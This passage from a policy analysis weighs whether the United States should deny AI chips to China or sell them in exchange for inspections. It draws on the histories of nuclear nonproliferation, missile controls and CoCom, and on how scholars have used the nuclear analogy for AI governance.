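If the domestic industry is strong, denial halves the country's compute but makes the amount inspectors cannot see two and a half times what it would be if imports were allowed. Customers who would have bought imported chips buy from local factories instead, and smugglers meet some of the remaining demand. If the domestic industry is weak and nobody smuggles, denial reduces both total compute and the amount inspectors cannot see.

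Denial reduces a country's total compute if its domestic and smuggled chips together come to less than the domestic and imported chips it would have had under open sale. It reduces uninspected compute only if they come to less than the domestic chips alone under open sale. The second condition is much harder to meet, because denial would have to lower domestic output, compared with open sale, by more than the number of smuggled chips.

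A ban on finished chips tends to raise domestic output, while a ban on chipmaking machines and memory lowers it. A supplier could therefore refuse to sell the machines but still sell the chips with tracking. If that held domestic output to 10 units, the country would have 90 units in total, of which only 10 would be uninspected. This is the fewest uninspected units of any policy here and almost the largest total.

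The example assumes that tracking works. If inspectors lost track of 30 of the 80 imported units, open sale would leave 50 units uninspected, the same as denial with a strong domestic industry. The buyer could also take the chips and later expel the inspectors, which would leave all 100 units uninspected, compared with 50 under denial. The threat of stopping new deliveries would deter this somewhat, because AI chips go out of date within a few years, but the supplier could not take back the chips it had sold.

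Total compute is the more important figure while no agreement limits what a country may do with its chips, because chips that inspectors can see may still do dangerous work. Without such limits, knowing where the chips are does not make anyone safer. A country with 100 visible units of compute can train larger models, run more AI agents and equip its armed forces better than a country with 15. US policy has aimed to reduce total compute.

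Uninspected compute limits the size of any programme that a country could run in secret under an agreement. If breaking the agreed limit takes 30 units working together, a country with 20 uninspected units could not break it secretly, but a country with 50 could. If it took only 10, none of the three policies in the table would be enough, and an agreement would work only if inspectors could also see the domestic chips.

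China today does not exactly match any of the rows. It has domestic, smuggled and legally imported chips, but no foreign inspector counts any of them for an AI agreement, so all the compute on its territory is classed as uninspected. The chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are easier to count, but the American rule of November 2026 is likely to reduce these rentals.

### Denial in support of inspection

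Many people who want inspections also want technology denial. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for pausing dangerous AI training that combines a global register of chips with export controls and caps on production. With fewer chips, there are fewer places to search, and a country that can hide 15 units can do much less with them than one that can hide 50.

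Export controls also stop a state that stays outside an agreement from buying chips freely. This benefit has few drawbacks to offset it when the controls apply to states and groups without a chip industry, because they must get every chip from abroad. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for tracking chips and stopping smuggling mainly because of the threat from terrorists and small hostile states. They expect the superpowers to restrain each other chiefly by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects.

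The stronger argument for denying chips to China is that a shortage gives Washington bargaining power. China has accepted inspections under this kind of pressure before, on a small scale. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced that it would restrict foreign companies whose governments blocked its end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that an exported item is where the buyer said it would be. That December, after China's commerce ministry had allowed the checks, the department removed more than 20 Chinese organisations from a warning list. These visits covered particular shipments, so they show only that Beijing will sometimes admit American inspectors when refusing would hurt its companies.

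The United States can use its export controls to obtain inspections only if it offers China sales in exchange. The longer the controls last without such an offer, the more chips China makes for itself and the less it needs what the United States could sell.

### Selling chips on conditions

A conditional sale explicitly offers a buyer chips in exchange for accepting inspection. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, under which a state could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of advanced AI. A state that refused would face the same export controls as now, so the proposal depends on those controls continuing to work.

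A modest version would cover only imported chips. Each sale would come with a location check, an entry in a register and a right to visit the data centre. CAIS Action Fund, an American campaign group, argues that location checks would let BIS approve more exports with less risk of diversion. It has in mind sales to friendly or neutral countries, but the same terms could apply to China. But domestic chips would go unmonitored, as did the reactors India built itself when it accepted safeguards only on imported ones. In the invented example, this is the case with 20 uninspected units.

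A stricter version would also require the buyer to declare its own factories and chips. That would bring uninspected compute close to zero if the buyer were honest, and it is the only version that would support a low limit on training. It is also a much larger demand, because China would have to open SMIC and Huawei to foreign inspectors while the United States was still trying to hold both companies back. Inspectors who learned a factory's yields would also know how well the controls were working. Beijing would probably want the machinery limits eased in return, which would increase the domestic output that inspectors had to track.

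Either version would have to overcome China's reluctance to buy. Beijing has limited purchases of the H200 even without inspections, so the offer of H200s is unlikely to be enough to persuade China to accept them. Better chips or high-bandwidth memory might be, but the pending ban on Blackwell sales would rule out the better chips for at least 18 months. Conditional sales would also add to China's total compute, so their supporters have to show that the inspections justify the increase. Inspections that confirmed only where the chips were would be of little value. They would be much more useful if both countries also agreed to a limit on what either could train, which would apply to American data centres too.

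## How far the nuclear and missile record applies to AI chips

Proposals to sell AI chips to China in return for inspections are modeled on the NPT. They assume that the chips are enough like nuclear goods for similar rules to work.

### Chips beside uranium and missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) instead compares training a model to enriching uranium, a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. This comparison fits better because a chip, like a centrifuge, is a machine, whereas uranium is a material that reactors use up.

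| | Nuclear plants and fuel | Missiles and space rockets | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a cut-off | Reactors stop when imported fuel runs out | Stages already delivered can still fly | Chips keep running but fall behind |
| Civilian buyers | Power companies and laboratories | Space agencies and satellite firms | Companies in almost every industry |
| Copying | Each kilogram takes new work to enrich | Each rocket takes new parts and labour | Anyone who has a trained model can copy it for almost nothing |
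| Outside checks | IAEA inspectors | Launch notices from some states | None |

Canada crippled the Karachi reactor within three years by stopping fuel, parts and advice. A chip supplier cannot disable a data centre this way, because a data centre needs new chips only to replace failed ones or to expand. Without new chips, however, it does fall behind. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.2-fold each year, a cluster that can match today's largest run could manage only about 6 per cent of the largest run in two years' time.

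A growing gap in chips helps if the danger is that China's armed forces will have better AI than America's. It only delays the danger that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, because that danger begins at a fixed level of ability, which a country with old chips will reach later. Nuclear weapons are closer to the second case, since North Korea built working missiles and centrifuges from old designs.

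Sastry and colleagues concede that nothing in nuclear proliferation resembles the release of a model's weights. Goswami gives the example of Meta's LLaMA, whose weights spread online in 2023 and could not be recalled. A country without enough chips to train such a model can download it, though it still needs chips to run the model for millions of users.

The civilian market for AI chips also makes refusing to sell more expensive for suppliers. When Russia gave up its engine contract with India, the United States could compensate it with $400 million of space station work. Nvidia once earned a fifth or more of its revenue in China, and no government is likely to replace that income.

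The nuclear record is least useful on safety. Denial cut India and Pakistan off from the people who had designed their reactors and knew their faults. A Chinese developer that cannot buy Nvidia's chips loses no comparable adviser, because Nvidia's expertise is in chips, not in making a chatbot refuse dangerous requests. No AI inspectorate exists, so denial cannot shut China out of one and could only make one harder to create. The IAEA had existed for almost two decades when the nuclear suppliers first met, so they could make its inspections a condition of sale. According to Gallagher and colleagues, twelve governments negotiated its founding, including the United States, the Soviet Union and India.

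### Computers and the Soviet Union

The closest older case to the AI chip controls is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to keep military technology, including computers, from the Soviet bloc. Its members, which included most NATO countries and Japan, met in Paris to agree on lists of restricted goods. CoCom had no treaty, and each government enforced the lists itself. It closed in 1994.

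CoCom members could ask for exceptions, and by the 1970s they were asking for thousands a year. Gallagher and colleagues report that American firms received exceptions for $18.6 million of computers in the first half of 1970, against $1.5 million in all of 1969. In 1970 Britain asked for American approval to sell fast computers with American parts to a Soviet physics institute at Serpukhov. The Pentagon objected that the computers could help design missiles. President Nixon approved the sale after the State Department and others judged that Britain's proposed safeguards would limit that risk. The sale is CoCom's nearest equivalent to a conditional sale of AI chips, although one institute is far easier to monitor than a national industry.

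The Soviet Union also stole a great deal of foreign technology. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes a KGB directorate, founded in 1963, that had about a thousand agents collecting it by the early 1980s. Some companies sold technology to the Soviet Union. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied milling machines that the Soviet navy used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba refused at first but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar machines.

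Two American estimates give some idea of what CoCom achieved. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work, credited controls with contributing to a lead of two to five years in electronics. The Pentagon later calculated that the whole American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. Together, these figures suggest that controls accounted for between a sixth and a half of the original lead. Neither source was neutral, since Mountain was judging his own work and the Pentagon wanted tighter rules.

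Lind and Mastanduno attribute most of the rest to the Soviet economy. Factory managers had quotas to meet, and adopting a new process could make them miss those quotas. At one chemical plant, managers made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three anticlockwise turns.

Chinese firms are much better at using foreign technology, so Lind and Mastanduno think the controls may even be speeding up Chinese innovation. Their examples include a 2023 Huawei phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip, and DeepSeek's R1 model. Both show that Chinese engineers are skilled, but neither shows that China can do without foreign chips. Three years after the phone appeared, Huawei's output of AI chips is still tiny compared with Nvidia's.

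### Quarrels among allies

Lind and Mastanduno argue that short lists of controlled goods usually grow, partly because civilian and military technology overlap. A Pentagon task force led by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, reported in 1976 that the United States should worry less about products and more about the know-how to make them. This reasoning lengthened the control list in the 1970s, because agencies added whatever they thought might be useful to an army. The same reasoning now supports restricting chipmaking machines more tightly than chips.

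Politicians also gain by looking tough. On 3 December 2026 senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China (McGuire, 2026, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). Some pressure for tighter rules comes from the AI industry. EconoTimes reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, opposes selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so he also has an interest in tighter rules.

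But the lists sometimes shrank. Gallagher and colleagues record that CoCom cut its list in 1954, 1957 and 1958, as fear of a general war faded after Korea. The H200 decision of December 2025 likewise loosened the chip rules, while the remote-access rule of November 2026 tightened them. The length of a list seems to depend on how threatened governments feel and what else they want from the rival.

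The worst quarrel came after Poland declared martial law in December 1981. The United States imposed sanctions that applied to European companies helping to build a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend", and European governments told their firms to ignore the ban and honour their contracts.

Lind and Mastanduno think allied cooperation will be harder now than it was under CoCom. The Soviet Union threatened most CoCom members directly, whereas China does not directly threaten the Netherlands or Germany militarily, and South Korea and Taiwan fear provoking it. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most a tenth of CoCom members' total trade, but China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It can also retaliate by withholding minerals. CoCom's decisions applied to all members at once. Today the United States negotiates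 with one government at a time, and Chinese firms have used the gaps between announcements to stockpile chips and machines.

The United States and its close partners still control the most advanced technology, which favours denial as much as it did in the nuclear and missile cases. Through the foreign direct product rule, Washington can also put heavy pressure on reluctant partners. A former American official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch restricted their exports only "under significant duress". This pressure has worked so far, but it gives foreign firms a reason to replace American parts. In satellites, where the United States imposed similar rules, American firms' share of the world market fell from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005.

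Lind and Mastanduno advise against founding a new CoCom, which is in tension with their complaint that today's controls lack an institution. They argue that a formal club would force countries such as South Korea to choose sides openly, and that some would decline. They would rather keep the controls narrow enough for partners to tolerate. This is sensible advice, but by their own account Washington seldom manages to do this.

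### Goswami's grid

Goswami tries to predict when denial works by looking at how much of the supply chain the refusing states control and how closely they cooperate.

| | Close cooperation | Little cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Strong control of supply | "Iron Gate": nuclear technology | "Fragile Bloc": American supercomputers refused to India |
| Weak control of supply | "Paper Wall": biotechnology | "Hollow Threat": encryption software in the 1990s |

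Nuclear technology fits badly in the Iron Gate, the category where controls are supposed to be most effective and leave few ways round them. Kemp found that states with modest means could build basic centrifuges with little or no outside help, and suppliers cannot have strong control over something a buyer can make for itself. Goswami accepts in an appendix that India, Pakistan and North Korea all succeeded. Suppliers also did not cooperate closely for much of the period. Goswami dates India's nuclear denial from 1974 to 2008, but the full NSG went more than thirteen of those years without meeting, and France, China and Russia all sent India fuel at some point.

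Goswami also counts Iraq in the 1980s as a complete success for denial. But Iraq made substantial progress by buying goods that no control list covered, and its programme ended only after a war and UN inspections. The rating is easier to defend for large power reactors, which few countries can build, and for states with few engineers.

The grid's main gap is that neither axis measures how hard the refused item is to make. A second grid, based on the target's research capability and choice of partners, also makes no distinction between a centrifuge and a lithography machine. Judged by how hard they are to make, AI chips are a better candidate for the Iron Gate than uranium enrichment is. Goswami says the chip controls seem to belong there at first, but elsewhere places them with the less cooperative cases because the allies do not work together smoothly.

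Goswami also argues that denial lasts longer in slow-moving fields such as nuclear technology than in fast-moving ones such as chips, but the opposite seems more likely for hardware. Ordinary engineering eventually became good enough to build centrifuges because the basic machine hardly changed. The historian Chris Miller, whom Lind and Mastanduno cite, explains that the Soviet Union stayed behind in chips because the West had moved on by the time Soviet engineers had copied a factory. Rapid change does weaken controls on software, because new ideas spread through papers and downloaded models. Goswami is right to rate controls on AI itself as a Paper Wall for this reason.

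Goswami expects the chip controls to hurt China badly for three to five years, and expects China to catch up within about a decade. The first prediction looks right. The second is possible, though even the most optimistic forecast for Huawei puts it far behind Nvidia in 2030.

### Did cooperation last longer than denial?

Gallagher and colleagues at the University of Maryland prefer cooperative management to denial, based on the same history. Their main example is the NPT, which all but five states have joined and most members have obeyed. They contrast it with CoCom, whose members kept revising and arguing over its lists.

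The evidence is a historical narrative, and the comparison isn't clean. The NPT never worked alone, because exporters added the Zangger Committee's list and then the NSG. The study says it is unclear whether this extra denial was worth its costs during the Cold War. It is equally unclear how well the treaty would have done without the extra denial. CoCom lasted 45 years and closed only after the Soviet bloc it targeted had collapsed.

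The two arrangements also had different aims. Washington and Moscow both wanted fewer nuclear-armed states, including among their own allies, so they could write rules together. They shared no interest in slowing Soviet computing, which was CoCom's purpose. Their nuclear cooperation may have lasted because they wanted the same thing. The United States and China might both want to keep AI-designed pathogens from terrorists, but they don't both want to hold back China's military AI, and an agreement on pathogens would not settle that dispute.

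The study also attributes economic losses to export controls, citing a fall in American goods exports from 8.2 per cent of national output in 1980 to 5.2 per cent in 1986, under the Reagan administration's strict rules. But the dollar rose steeply in the first half of the 1980s, which made all American goods more expensive abroad, including those that needed no licence. The satellite figures are better evidence because they concern one controlled product.

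The study cites Dinshaw Mistry's estimate that making key components at home delayed India's ballistic missile programme by five years and raised its cost by 10 per cent. Gallagher and colleagues argue that the value of such a delay depends on what suppliers do with it. By that argument, a few extra years from chip controls would help AI safety only if governments used them to reach an agreement.

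According to the June 2023 study, the most powerful governments and companies would consider controls on AI as a whole neither feasible nor desirable. Controls on chips are more feasible by the study's own criteria, which allow for government control of physical goods that pass through a few suppliers.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Some critics would drop the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) argues that the two technologies are too different for an agency like the IAEA to work for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the comparison raises false hopes and distracts from practical rules for particular industries. Others point out that AI is useful almost everywhere, that private companies develop it, and that governments disagree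 about how dangerous it is.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes, among other differences, that centrifuges shed distinctive particles that inspectors can detect at some distance, while AI training leaves no comparable trace. Baker nevertheless thinks governments could make AI agreements about as easy to verify as past nuclear ones if they focused on chips and prepared the verification methods in time. The obvious difficulty is compute that goes uninspected.

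Critics often add that AI has had no Hiroshima to frighten governments into acting. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* considers that account too simple. The dates support the paper's view, since the NPT did not open for signature until 23 years after the bombing, and the United States spread reactor technology around the world in the meantime.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz finds that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies ideas such as deterrence, warns of past mistakes and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* would also keep some arms control concepts, and it cites the arms race as a warning that unchecked competition spreads unsafe technology.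 Hatz's sample favours her conclusion, since she included only works that use the nuclear case to make recommendations. Her point about mistakes still holds up well, because policymakers can learn from a failed policy without copying it.

The failure of the Baruch Plan bears directly on chip sales. In 1946 the United States proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. According to one work Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China could make the same objection to an agreement that opened Huawei's factories to inspectors but left American data centres closed.
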